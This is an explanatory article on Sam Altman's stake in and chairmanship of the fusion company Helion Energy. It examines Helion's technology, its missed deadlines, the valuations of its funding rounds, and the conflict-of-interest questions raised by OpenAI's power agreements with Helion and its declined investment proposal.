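# Sam Altman's investment in and chairmanship of Helion Energy

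## What Helion is building and how it has kept to its deadlines

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was previously president of Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and advice in exchange for shares. From 2015 until March 2026 he was also chairman of Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate electricity by fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. As chairman, he headed the board of directors, which oversees the chief executive. He led the $500 million funding round that Helion (2021) announced, and he still owns a large stake.

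Altman's tie to Helion matters because AI data centres use a great deal of electricity. OpenAI wants to buy power, Helion wants to sell it, and Altman has had an interest in both companies. The usual remedy for such a conflict is recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest. Helion's first customer is Microsoft rather than OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft signed a power purchase agreement, which is a contract to buy electricity from a producer, often before the plant exists. Helion is still building its plant and has yet to show that its method can produce any surplus electricity.

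### The machine and its fuel

Most designs for fusion power stations use the heat of the reaction to boil water and turn a turbine. Helion wants to skip the boiler and take electricity straight from the plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from its nuclei. Its machine is a long tube that works in pulses. Helion's *Engineered for power generation* and Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* (May 2026) describe one pulse as follows:

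1. At each end of the tube, the machine heats a puff of gas into plasma. Currents inside the plasma make a magnetic field that closes on itself and holds the plasma together as a ring, rather like a smoke ring. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration.
2. Magnets fire the two rings at each other at about a million miles an hour. They collide in the middle and merge, and the collision heats them.
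3. Coils around the middle section squeeze the merged plasma with a much stronger field, until it is denser and hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius.
4. Some of the nuclei fuse. The energy they release makes the plasma expand.
5. The expanding plasma pushes back against the field of the coils. A changing magnetic field drives a current in a coil (this is Faraday's law), and the current flows back into the capacitors, the devices that stored the electricity for the pulse.

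All of this takes a fraction of a millisecond. Helion compares the last step to the regenerative brakes of an electric car in its *Frequently asked questions*. Polaris, Helion's seventh and latest prototype, is 19 metres long. Its capacitors can deliver 50 megajoules per pulse and would fill 150 shipping containers.

Recovering energy this way works only for particles with an electric charge, and that explains Helion's unusual choice of fuel. The easiest mixture to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. But about four fifths of the energy from that reaction leaves with a neutron, which has no charge and flies straight out through the magnetic field. Helion's chief executive and co-founder, David Kirtley, in *Explaining Helion’s fusion fuel* (2024), gives the alternative, deuterium with a light form of helium:

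deuterium + helium-3 → helium-4 (3.6 MeV) + proton (14.7 MeV)

Each fusion of deuterium and helium-3 releases 18.3 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles). Both products carry a charge, so in principle the coils can recover their energy. The reaction needs a temperature of about 200 million degrees, whereas deuterium and tritium begin to fuse at around 50 million.

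The other difficulty is that helium-3 is very rare on Earth. Helion plans to make its own by fusing deuterium nuclei with each other in the same plasma. Hale (2025), in *How to engineer a renewable deuterium–helium-3 fusion fuel cycle*, explains that half of those reactions produce helium-3 directly. The other half produce tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12.3 years, or about 5.5 per cent a year. Helion would filter both out of the exhaust and store the tritium in metal alloys while it decays.

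Because tritium takes years to decay into helium-3, a new plant that neither buys nor loses helium-3 needs roughly two deuterium–deuterium reactions for every helium-3 nucleus it burns. The ratio falls to one only after decades, when old tritium decays as fast as the plant makes new tritium. Each of those reactions releases about a fifth as much energy as the main one, and Kirtley himself writes that fusing deuterium alone yields less energy than it takes. Hale answers that a plant can start with little helium-3 and use more as the stock grows. Helion also plans to run its machines partly on tritium at first. That is a workable fuel plan, but the early plants would run on mixtures that suit the coils less well.

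### What would count as net electricity

Net electricity means recovering more electricity from a fusion machine than the machine uses. It is easy to confuse with scientific gain, the ratio of fusion energy to the energy that heats the fuel. The National Ignition Facility, a government laser laboratory in California, raised that ratio above 1 in 2022. The shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

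Helion hopes to go the other way round, with net electricity at a scientific gain *below* 1. The argument in Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* is that a machine which gets nearly all its input energy back needs fusion only to cover the shortfall. A simple sum shows how much hangs on "nearly". Suppose a pulse puts energy E into the plasma, fusion adds F in charged particles, and the coils recover a share η of the total. The capacitors finish fuller than they started if

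η(E + F) > E, or F/E > (1 − η)/η

If η is 95 per cent, fusion has to add only about 5 per cent of the input energy, but at 85 per cent it has to add about 18 per cent. For a 50-megajoule pulse, that means roughly 2.6 or 8.8 megajoules, and even the lower figure is not far below the yield of the laser laboratory's 2022 shot. Pumps, cooling and the rest of a power station would increase the amount required. Helion reports that it has measured efficient recovery of magnetic energy in its prototypes, but its figure of over 95 per cent for a fusing plasma is a projection. Troy Carter, who directs the Fusion Energy Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery would be a real advantage for Helion if the company can do it.

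In February 2026, Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and become the first privately developed machine to show measurable deuterium–tritium fusion. There is little reason to doubt either result. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed diagnostic data and reported evidence for both. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (2026), by Helion's head of radiation safety, Michael Hua, describes several independent detectors, including diamond sensors that identified neutrons at the energy specific to deuterium–tritium fusion. The first deuterium–tritium pulse gave about ten times the neutron signal of an ordinary deuterium pulse.

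None of this demonstrates net electricity, and a higher temperature would not do so either. Temperature measures how fast the particles move, but net electricity also depends on how many of them fuse before the plasma falls apart and how much energy the coils recover. Hua gives no total for the fusion energy because the figure was still being refined, and he writes that the company still has to "drive more fusion by orders of magnitude", meaning a hundred times or more. The record temperature is also below the roughly 200 million degrees that helium-3 requires. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted in its report on the milestones that Helion had yet to generate usable energy.

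### The scientific dispute

John Slough, one of Helion's founders, spent decades working on field-reversed configurations and hired Kirtley at his small research company around 2008. He has since split with Helion and criticized its design. He told Scientific American that firing the plasma rings together at such speed and then compressing them sets off instabilities, and that the plasma suffers a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic flux that holds it together before enough fusion can happen. He considers helium-3 fusion, which requires even higher temperatures, physically implausible in this design.

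Kirtley replies that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models, which ignore that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since it is easier to keep a plasma stable for a millisecond than for minutes. But a power plant needs larger plasmas, and Helion concedes that these tend to lose one of the effects that keep them stable and that it has to compensate by shaping them into longer rings. Hua describes the same problem more mildly, listing "larger and more stable" rings among the work still ahead.

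Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his co-authors challenged a different assumption in comments published in the *Journal of Fusion Energy* in February 2026. They were responding to a 2023 paper in which Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy set out the physics case for deuterium and helium-3. The energy gains in that paper depend on the nuclei staying far hotter than the electrons around them, because only the nuclei fuse and heat that passes to the electrons is mostly wasted. But nuclei and electrons keep colliding, which evens out their temperatures. When Lackner's group included that heat transfer, they found the conditions for a working plant "much more demanding" than Kirtley and Milroy had suggested.

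Helion does not deny the transfer, but it told Scientific American that the analysis leaves out the timing of its pulses. It says the nuclei need to stay hotter only until they have fused and the coils have recovered the energy. The disagreement is therefore about whether that happens before the electrons warm up too much. Measuring the temperatures of the nuclei and electrons through a full Polaris pulse would do much to settle it. A shorter pulse gives the electrons less time to warm up, but it also gives the nuclei less time to fuse, and Helion lists longer confinement and compression among the main things it has yet to achieve.

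A second paper from 2026, by the French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas, concludes that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He called Helion's assumptions "wrong by orders of magnitude", as Neuhauser reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026), but acknowledged that he is pessimistic about every fusion company. Helion answers that modern electronics recover far more energy than those in the older experiments behind such estimates. By the calculation above, that would help a great deal if the 95 per cent recovery rate holds with a fusing plasma in the machine.

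Outsiders cannot check whether it does. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Carter told Scientific American, adding that it is hard to judge where the company is heading without more data. Helion replies that it shares some results through journals, conferences and direct talks with experts, and keeps the rest proprietary for now. Its technical library includes peer-reviewed work, such as the 2023 paper that Lackner's group criticised, but the conference papers there that name Polaris are about a measuring instrument and computer simulations. In February, Helion showed data privately to a few experts. Doing so can support a particular claim, but it does not let Slough or Lackner check their own calculations against the data.

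### Promises and outcomes

Helion's forecasts have been slipping for a decade. In 2015 Kirtley expected scientific gain within three years. When the question came up again in 2023 because of the Microsoft contract, a representative declined to say whether Helion had achieved this and explained that the first timelines had assumed faster fundraising, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*.

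That explanation fits the next promise less well, because Helion made it in November 2021, when it announced its $500 million in funding. It said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but Polaris only began operating at the end of that year. As of May 2026, Scientific American had found no published results confirming net power from Polaris.

By then Helion had changed the goal. Polaris now has to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which Helion defines as making fusion energy and turning some of it into electricity in the capacitors. A machine could pass that test and still finish every pulse with less stored energy than it started with. Helion says it changed the goal because "net electricity" has no agreed definition, since people draw the boundary of the machine in different places. They do, as the laser example shows, but Helion already measures the energy in its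 capacitors before and after each pulse, so it could have kept the goal and specified that boundary. The company also describes the old wording as something it used in a 2021 headline, but the body of that announcement also gave net electricity as the milestone for Polaris. In its May 2026 update, Helion still listed even the lesser demonstration as work to do.

Scientific American reports that Helion's contract with Microsoft commits it to open its first plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington, by 2028 and to supply 50 megawatts by the following year. GeekWire reports that missing a deadline would bring financial penalties from both Microsoft and Constellation, the energy company that is to market the power. Those penalties make the deadlines harder to reword. Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, described the obligation more narrowly at a conference in 2026, saying that Orion must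 connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028.

The difference matters because Helion itself has moved towards the narrower reading. In July 2025, when work began at Malaga, Helion (2025) said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Neuhauser found that during 2026 the company removed from its website the prediction that Orion would be producing electricity by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now refers to "initial operations beginning in 2028", and the company has not said whether these include supplying any power. Siebens told the same conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and would do so in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest date, which is full power by the end of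 2030.

The delay to full power is only about a year compared with the contract as first described, because the 2023 plan already allowed for a gradual start. Helion has retreated further on its promise to supply electricity in 2028. It may now be able to meet its obligation for that year with a plant that is connected and running but sells no electricity.

Some of the design is also still open. In May 2026 GeekWire described a new test machine called Tiny Merge, less than an eighth the size of Polaris, which Helion wants to use to study how the plasma rings form and merge. The company had studied this with earlier prototypes, but new results raised further questions. It planned to have the machine running by the end of the summer, which would leave about two years to apply what it learns to Orion. Helion presents this as the quick way to learn, and a small machine is surely cheaper to alter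 than a large one. But forming and merging the rings are the first two steps of the pulse, and Helion is still studying them while the walls of the power station go up. Orion has to export fifty megawatts after powering its own pulses. That is fifty megajoules every second, as much as the entire Polaris capacitor bank holds.

Kirtley told GeekWire in 2025 that being aggressive with new technology and timelines carries a risk, but he thinks clean and constant power is worth the risk. Others in the field expect fusion power to take longer. Carter considers a pilot plant feasible in the 2030s. TechSpot reported that Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant somewhere could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, but he expects a commercial reactor only around the middle of the century.

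## Altman's path from Y Combinator to chairman and a one-third stake

Altman has known Helion since its founders were a small research team working on government grants. In early 2014 he spent several days at the company's office in Redmond, Washington, bringing fusion textbooks with him. Kirtley recalls in *Why the AI Industry Is Betting on a Fusion Energy Breakthrough* (Booth, 2025) that Helion was focused on research and development when Altman arrived, and that by the time he left he had persuaded the company to take a faster route to building power plants.

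Altman chose Helion after looking around the field. He told Loizos, in *A peek into the future as Sam Altman sees it*, that when an area seems really important to him, he tries to find the best company in it. In energy, he wanted the best fusion company and the best fission company (today's nuclear plants use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei). He thought both could succeed because "we desperately need more cheap energy".

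### Y Combinator's money and his own

Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. According to Contrary Research, he wanted it to invest more of its money in "hard tech", meaning companies that need years of research and engineering, and especially in nuclear energy. Helion joined the Y Combinator programme in 2014.

Accounts differ on whether Altman first invested in Helion in 2014 or 2015, probably because they confuse his investment with Y Combinator's. Y Combinator, which Altman ran, put $1 million into Helion in July 2014, according to Business Insider, which cited the PitchBook database. Altman invested $9.5 million of his own money in 2015 and became chairman, according to Booth. Helion also dates his involvement as an investor to 2015. His investment was more than twice what a federal research agency awarded Helion that year, which was just under $4 million.

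Most of what the public knows about Altman's work as chairman comes from Kirtley. In *Announcing Helion's latest fundraise of $500 million* (2021), Kirtley credited him with help on "strategy and focus". In 2025 he told GeekWire that Altman focused on "hyper growth", particularly in the early days, and kept asking how Helion could grow faster and test more. Altman also recruited for the company on his personal blog. In *Helion Needs You*, an undated post from before 2024, he appealed for electrical and mechanical engineers and called the talent of new recruits the biggest influence on whether Helion would succeed.

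Helion's emphasis on speed helps explain why physicists such as Carter have so little data to judge it by. At a 2023 event, published as OpenAI's *Fusion Energy* (2023), Kirtley gave Y Combinator part of the credit for changing how his team worked. He said he did not forbid his scientists to publish, but asked whether building the next machine would be more exciting, and put the money into building it.

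This praise comes from a chief executive whose board Altman headed, and apart from the story of the 2014 visit, he describes few specific decisions. Kirtley might have built bigger and faster without Altman if he had found the money elsewhere. But he has told much the same story for years, and it fits Helion's record. The company moved from one prototype to the next and began work on a power plant before its latest prototype had shown net electricity.

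In November 2021 Altman's title changed to executive chairman, a role that usually involves helping to run the company as well as heading the board. Kirtley wrote of an "expanded role" and of working more closely with Altman, but he did not explain what the role added. Altman was still chief executive of OpenAI, so the job cannot have been full-time. CleanTech Alliance's *OpenAI and Former Y Combinator CEO Praises Helion Energy* (2023) quoted an early 2023 interview in which he called Helion "the other thing beside OpenAI that I spend a lot of time on".

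### The November 2021 funding round

Altman's new title coincided with Helion's Series E funding round, which raised $500 million. Altman supplied $375 million of that, according to Goodwin's *Helion Completes $500 Million Series E Financing* (2021). Goodwin is the law firm that advised him on the deal, so its figure is more reliable than the $350 million that GeekWire gave in 2025. The other $125 million came from existing investors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the investment firms Mithril Capital and Capricorn.

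Axios reported a post-money valuation of $3 billion and called the round the largest venture capital investment in fusion up to then. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, in this case $500 million, so the investors valued Helion at $2.5 billion before the round. That was twice the $1.25 billion valuation that Sacra's *Helion Energy* lists for the previous round, in September 2020.

The price deserves some caution because a lead investor normally negotiates the terms with the company, and Altman, the lead investor, also chaired Helion's board. The other investors Helion named already owned shares, so no named new investor had tested the price. Still, Altman had little reason to push it up, since he was the main buyer and a higher price would have given him fewer shares for his $375 million.

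The deal also included another $1.7 billion if Helion reached performance milestones. Helion did not disclose the milestones, who would provide the money, or the price per share. Staged funding suits an experimental company because investors can hold back the larger sum until the machine works. A speaker at the OpenAI event, apparently Altman, similarly argued that unlimited money at the start does not make a project go fastest, and that the time for such funding would come when Helion began to expand manufacturing.

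Helion seems to have received little or none of the $1.7 billion. It put its total funding at $1.5 billion in June 2026, and the three rounds from 2021 onwards account for $1.39 billion of that. Describing the 2021 deal as a $2.2 billion investment would therefore be a mistake.

### How large a bet it was

Both Axios and Goodwin called the $375 million Altman's largest investment up to that time, and there is no reason to doubt this in cash terms. His next largest known commitment from those years was $180 million for Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to the human lifespan. MIT Technology Review (2023) revealed that he had supplied the whole sum.

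Altman told the magazine that he "took all my liquid net worth and put it into these two companies", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated. The two commitments total $555 million, about two thirds of it for Helion. Liquid net worth includes cash and assets that can be sold quickly, but not shares in private start-ups, of which Altman owned many. He was putting nearly all his ready money at risk, but he would not have been poor if both companies had failed.

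By October 2025, Booth was using a more careful phrase, "one of the largest personal bets" in a portfolio worth billions. That wording is safer because Altman has invested in Helion again since 2021 without disclosing the amount, and an investment's value can grow far beyond the cash put in. In the interview that CleanTech Alliance quoted, Altman said "Helion is more than an investment to me", citing the time he spent on the company and his excitement about its prospects.

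### Why he wanted cheap energy

When Altman announced the investment in 2021, he did not mention AI. He said that if Helion succeeded, "we can avert climate disaster" and give people a much better life. In his blog post, he set out two goals for Helion, which were to sell electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and to have enough factory capacity to build power plants for the world's current demand within ten years. At that price, he wrote, efficient carbon capture would become practical, so continuing to use petrol for a while would be less of a problem. He also forecast that Helion would demonstrate "Q > 1" in 2024. Q usually stands for scientific gain, which no private company had brought above 1 by October 2025, according to Booth.

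Kirtley gave figures at the OpenAI event that can be used to check the one-cent goal. He believed Helion could build its generators for less than $1 per watt, and it was designing the plant for Microsoft to last 15 years. At $1 per watt, a kilowatt of capacity costs $1,000. Running continuously at full power for 15 years, it would produce about 131,000 kilowatt-hours. Construction alone would therefore cost about 0.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving about a quarter of a cent for fuel, staff, repairs and interest. Borrowing the construction money at 5 per cent would by itself raise the cost to about 1.1 cents.

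The goal is therefore conceivable, but it requires machines that cost well under $1 per watt or last much longer than 15 years. Kirtley said he eventually wanted them to last 60 years. At the same interest rate, that lifespan would reduce the construction cost to about 0.6 cents. All these figures assume that a generator fires about once a second and never stops for maintenance.

Kirtley had an equally ambitious manufacturing goal of building a gigawatt of capacity per day, as much as one large nuclear reactor. Ten years at that rate would yield about 3,650 gigawatts, close to the 4,000 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants he said were running worldwide. At $1 per watt, Helion would be making $1 billion worth of machines every day. An investor who saw even a small chance of that outcome could reasonably invest in a company with no product at a $3 billion valuation.

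AI became a more prominent part of Altman's case in 2023. He linked Helion to AI at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, Fortune (2023) reported in the week after Helion announced its contract with Microsoft. At the OpenAI event, he interviewed Kirtley in front of members of an OpenAI discussion group, and a questioner asked Altman what very cheap electricity would make possible. He first answered "a lot of flops", meaning a lot of computing, then called energy and intelligence "the two fundamental inputs to everything else that we want". The host had introduced him as the head of OpenAI and a former president of Y Combinator but had not mentioned that he chaired Helion.

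Altman argues that people can make or do almost anything more cheaply if energy and intelligence are cheap, and that each helps to provide the other. AI needs electricity, and he suggested that AI might in turn improve the supply chains on which power plants depend. Cheap energy would be worth pursuing even without AI, for things like clean water and carbon capture. But AI data centres, unlike those uses, offer Helion rich customers who want large amounts of constant power now. One of the two men, again apparently Altman, predicted that by 2035 Helion's machines would be able to generate a significant share of the world's electricity. He expected the public grid to lag behind, so that customers would ask for power directly at their data centres. Someone who believed that would naturally want to own part of both the power company and the AI company. The same belief made OpenAI an obvious customer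 for Helion, which gave Altman a conflict of interest.

### From an eighth of the company to about a third

In May 2026 Altman confirmed under oath that he owned roughly a third of Helion, GeekWire reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. That is more than the 12.5 per cent that a $375 million investment buys at a $3 billion post-money valuation. Financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025.

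Helion's latest valuation at that point was $5.425 billion post-money, set in January 2025 when it raised $425 million in a Series F round from Altman and others, including the Japanese technology investor SoftBank (Helion, 2025). Altman's $1.65 billion is 30.4 per cent of that valuation. A third would have been worth about $1.8 billion, so he may have been rounding up, or the disclosures may have valued some of his shares below the price of the newest ones.

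The table gives the rounds with a known valuation and treats the 2020 valuation as post-money. In the last of these rounds, Helion (2026) raised $465 million from a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital.

| Round | Date | Raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Altman's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series D | September 2020 | $40 million | $1.25 billion | 3.2% | unknown |
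| Series E | November 2021 | $500 million | $3 billion | 16.7% | $375 million |
| Series F | January 2025 | $425 million | $5.425 billion | 7.8% | took part, amount undisclosed |
| Series G | June 2026 | $465 million | $15.5 billion | 3.0% | not among the named investors |

Every funding round creates new shares, which dilutes the stake of anyone who does not buy more. After Series F, the 12.5 per cent that Altman bought for $375 million in 2021 had shrunk to about 11.5 per cent. That purchase does not account for the rest of his stake, which is larger, at almost 19 per cent of the company.

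Series F cannot account for all of it, because the whole round amounted to only 7.8 per cent of Helion and at least seven other investors took part. Altman must therefore have acquired at least 11 per cent of the company in some other way.

His $9.5 million investment from 2015 is the most likely explanation, and it could account for the entire gap. Based on the rounds in the table, Altman would have needed about a quarter of Helion before Series D to end up with the missing 19 per cent. His $9.5 million would have bought a quarter of the company at a post-money valuation of about $37 million, an unremarkable price for a start-up with promising prototypes and no revenue. The actual valuation would have to be somewhat lower, because Helion probably issued other shares between 2015 and 2020, for instance to employees. Altman may also have bought more shares in those years.

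This is a reconstruction, and nobody outside the company can confirm it without knowing what Helion was worth in 2015. Some reports also mention warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, but neither Helion's funding announcements nor GeekWire's account of the testimony mentions any. Any warrants could matter a great deal, because a right to buy at the 2021 price would have become very valuable by 2026, but the figures can be explained without them.

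It is also unclear how much control the stake gives Altman. Companies can issue shares with different voting rights, so a third of the shares may not carry a third of the votes.

### What the stake is worth now

Helion's valuation nearly tripled between Series F and Series G, as Mathur noted for Reuters in June 2026. Altman's disclosed holding can be carried forward to the new price. The calculation takes Helion's value just before the Series G money came in and compares it with the valuation after Series F:

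$1.65 billion × (15.5 − 0.465) / 5.425 ≈ $4.6 billion

This estimate assumes that Altman neither bought nor sold shares after the disclosure and that Helion issued no other shares between the rounds. He would then own about 29.5 per cent of the company, and the shares he bought for $375 million in 2021 would account for about $1.7 billion of the estimate. Most of the stake's estimated value therefore comes from shares whose purchase price is not public. If he owned a full third in May 2026, the stake would be worth about $5 billion.

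The paper value of Altman's stake is also a generous measure. In June, investors paid $465 million for 3 per cent of Helion, which has yet to sell any electricity, and the valuation applies their price to all the other shares, including Altman's. New investors in start-ups often get extra protection, such as the right to be repaid first if the company is sold, which makes their shares worth more than older ones. If Altman tried to sell ten times as much as they bought, he would almost certainly have to accept a lower price.

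Helion added another $35 million to its Series G in September, bringing the round to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026). If the new investors paid the June price, the addition slightly reduced Altman's percentage but left the value of his shares unchanged.

In October the US government also offered Helion up to $175 million under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American semiconductor work. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* that the money would help Helion develop chips that handle its machines' large electrical pulses more efficiently. The award still needed a final agreement, and Helion planned to add $50 million of private investment, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026).

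In return, the government would receive non-voting shares, Stenlund (2026) reported in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, citing the Financial Times. At the June valuation, $175 million would buy about 1.1 per cent of Helion and reduce Altman's share by about a third of a percentage point.

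## OpenAI's dealings with Helion and Altman's exit from the board

A large customer would increase the value of Helion and of Altman's stake in it. OpenAI's board was considering a power deal with Helion by 2023, and the two companies reached agreements in 2024 and in March 2026. OpenAI has received no electricity under them because Helion has none to sell. OpenAI turned down a request from Altman to invest in Helion.

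### The first proposal and the 2024 agreement

The earliest known proposal for a deal with Helion came before OpenAI's board while Shivon Zilis was a director, between 2020 and 2023. OpenAI would have signed a large energy supply agreement with Helion, which had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Zilis described the proposal in 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, according to Local News Matters. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, both had a financial interest in Helion. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reported that Brockman confirmed in his testimony that he has a stake.

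Zilis said the board knew about both men's interests and that neither voted on the deal, but she still disliked it. Compared with the other deals the board had considered, she found it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology".

Her tone deserves some caution, since she worked for Musk at three of his companies and has four children with him. But she had no obvious reason to invent the disclosure and the abstentions, because they help Altman's side. She listed the proposal among the incidents that made her doubt Altman's candour, which is odd if the board knew about his interest. Her complaint makes more sense as one about judgement, since an AI company was considering a big commitment to an unproven source of energy and two of its leaders had money in the seller.

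Her testimony leaves unclear who proposed the deal and whether the board approved it. The first confirmed agreement dates from 2024, after Zilis had left. The board may have dropped the idea and returned to it later, or the negotiations may have taken that long.

In early June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Helion was in talks to sell OpenAI electricity for its data centres. Axios (2024), summarising the report, said Altman had recused himself from the talks. At the time Helion still expected Polaris to produce electricity before the end of the year, so a supply of fusion power seemed closer than it was.

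OpenAI and Helion reached an agreement in 2024, though Helion did not announce it. Altman testified in May 2026 that it was "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future, GeekWire reported. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, another account of the testimony, adds that Helion would first have to get its fusion technology to work.

Altman's description sounds like an option, a right to buy without an obligation. Options suit a buyer who is unsure of the seller. OpenAI would lose little if Helion failed, unless it paid for the right or promised something else in return. The companies have not published the price, quantity or dates. If the agreement is as loose as Altman's description suggests, it is hard to call it a "major bet". In that case, either the proposal that Zilis saw was more binding, or she judged it too harshly.

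### SoftBank's investment

Altman later asked SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, to back Helion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). At the time, Helion was raising the Series F round that it announced in January 2025, and SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026) lists SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 among the investors in the round.

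The whole Helion round was $425 million, about 1 per cent of what SoftBank was preparing to put into OpenAI. SoftBank wanted a large share of OpenAI, so it had an obvious reason to do Altman a small favour. Son's personal involvement also makes the deal look less like a routine investment. Still, there is no public evidence that Altman made one deal a condition of the other, and SoftBank could have had its own reasons to invest in Helion, since it was about to own part of OpenAI, which needs a great deal of electricity.

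### The $500 million proposal

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, Berber Jin and Kate Clark reported in the Journal on 16 April 2026. That would have been half of the $1 billion Helion expected to raise in the round. Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running low on cash, according to Business Today.

The exact date of the proposal is not public, but it must fall between January 2025 and April 2026. The Journal described $35 billion as more than six times Helion's previous worth, which matches the January 2025 valuation of $5.425 billion, and OpenAI had refused by the time the story appeared. The proposal most likely dates from late 2025 or early 2026, because a company that had just raised $425 million would not normally run short of cash within a few months, and Business Today describes the internal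 discussions as recent.

Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some stayed out of a Slack channel for discussing the investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. The House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted the Journal's description of these employees as "unnerved" in a letter asking Altman about conflicts of interest. The employees' worry was reasonable, as Musk was already suing OpenAI and his lawyer did question Altman about Helion that May. Because some employees avoided the channel, OpenAI's internal messages probably understate the opposition to the investment.

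OpenAI declined to invest. It is not public who made that decision, or whether the reason was the technology, the price or Altman's interest.

The price alone would have been a good reason for OpenAI not to invest. In June 2026 a group led by Thrive Capital invested in Helion at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, 44 per cent of the $35 billion Altman had proposed. If Altman's figure was also post-money, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought 1.4 per cent of Helion, compared with 3.2 per cent at the June price.

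Altman would have gained far more than the value of the stake OpenAI stood to own. If Helion had raised the full $1 billion at a $35 billion valuation, his stake would have been worth about $10.3 billion on paper, compared with roughly $4.6 billion at the June price.

The June price is an imperfect check on Altman's. OpenAI's refusal may have lowered it, since a failed attempt to raise $1 billion weakens a company's bargaining position with the next investor. Other factors may have raised it. Business Today describes Thrive, the lead investor, as closely associated with Altman, so it was not a complete outsider, and Helion by then had a power agreement with OpenAI to show investors.

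By April, Helion had cut its target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. It eventually raised twice that amount, so there was plenty of demand at around $15 billion. But no other investor has publicly offered to buy at $35 billion.

### The March 2026 power agreement

OpenAI was more willing to arrange to buy Helion's electricity than to buy its shares. On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about an electricity purchase. Under the proposed deal, Helion would guarantee OpenAI a share of its production, starting at 12.5 per cent. The quantities under discussion were 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Power Magazine's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy* gave the same quantities, citing its own sources.

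Those amounts are far larger than anything Helion has promised its other customers, Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor. Five gigawatts is 100 times the planned output of Orion.

| Customer | Power | Plants of Orion's size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50 megawatts | 1 | operations from 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |
| Nucor | 500 megawatts | 10 | 2030s |
| OpenAI, first stage | 5 gigawatts | 100 | 2030 |
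| OpenAI, second stage | 50 gigawatts | 1,000 | 2035 |

If Orion starts up at the end of 2028 and Helion can copy it immediately, Helion would have to finish about one plant a week for two years to reach 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Reaching 50 gigawatts by the end of 2035 would take another 900 plants, or one every two days.

Helion is preparing to build more than one plant. It has been setting up a factory to assemble capacitors, and Orion needs about 2,500 capacitor units. Sofia Gizzi, Helion's director of production, told GeekWire that the factory could supply Orion at half its capacity or less, and that its high-volume lines were for "the next machine". But 100 plants of the same design would need 250,000 units. Kirtley's long-term goal is to add a gigawatt of capacity per day. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would take five days, and such numbers may come from a goal like that.

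If 5 gigawatts were 12.5 per cent of Helion's output in 2030, the company would be producing 40 gigawatts, as much as 800 plants the size of Orion. The percentage and the quantity may instead be separate terms, with OpenAI entitled to 12.5 per cent of whatever Helion produces, up to a limit. If Helion had only 50 megawatts of capacity in 2030, OpenAI's share would then be about 6 megawatts.

The difference determines who bears the risk if Helion builds too few plants. A promise to deliver 5 gigawatts would put Helion in breach, while a promise of a share of production would leave OpenAI to look for power elsewhere. The second reading is more plausible. Power Magazine wrote of "as much as" 5 gigawatts and "up to" 50, which suggests ceilings, and a company with one plant under construction seems unlikely to guarantee the output of a hundred.

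### Whether the companies signed a contract

Axios described a basic framework with many conditions still open, including where Helion would generate the power. On the same day, Helion told GeekWire that it had announced no customer agreements beyond those with Microsoft and Nucor. That statement does not rule out an agreement that Helion had signed but not announced, as in 2024.

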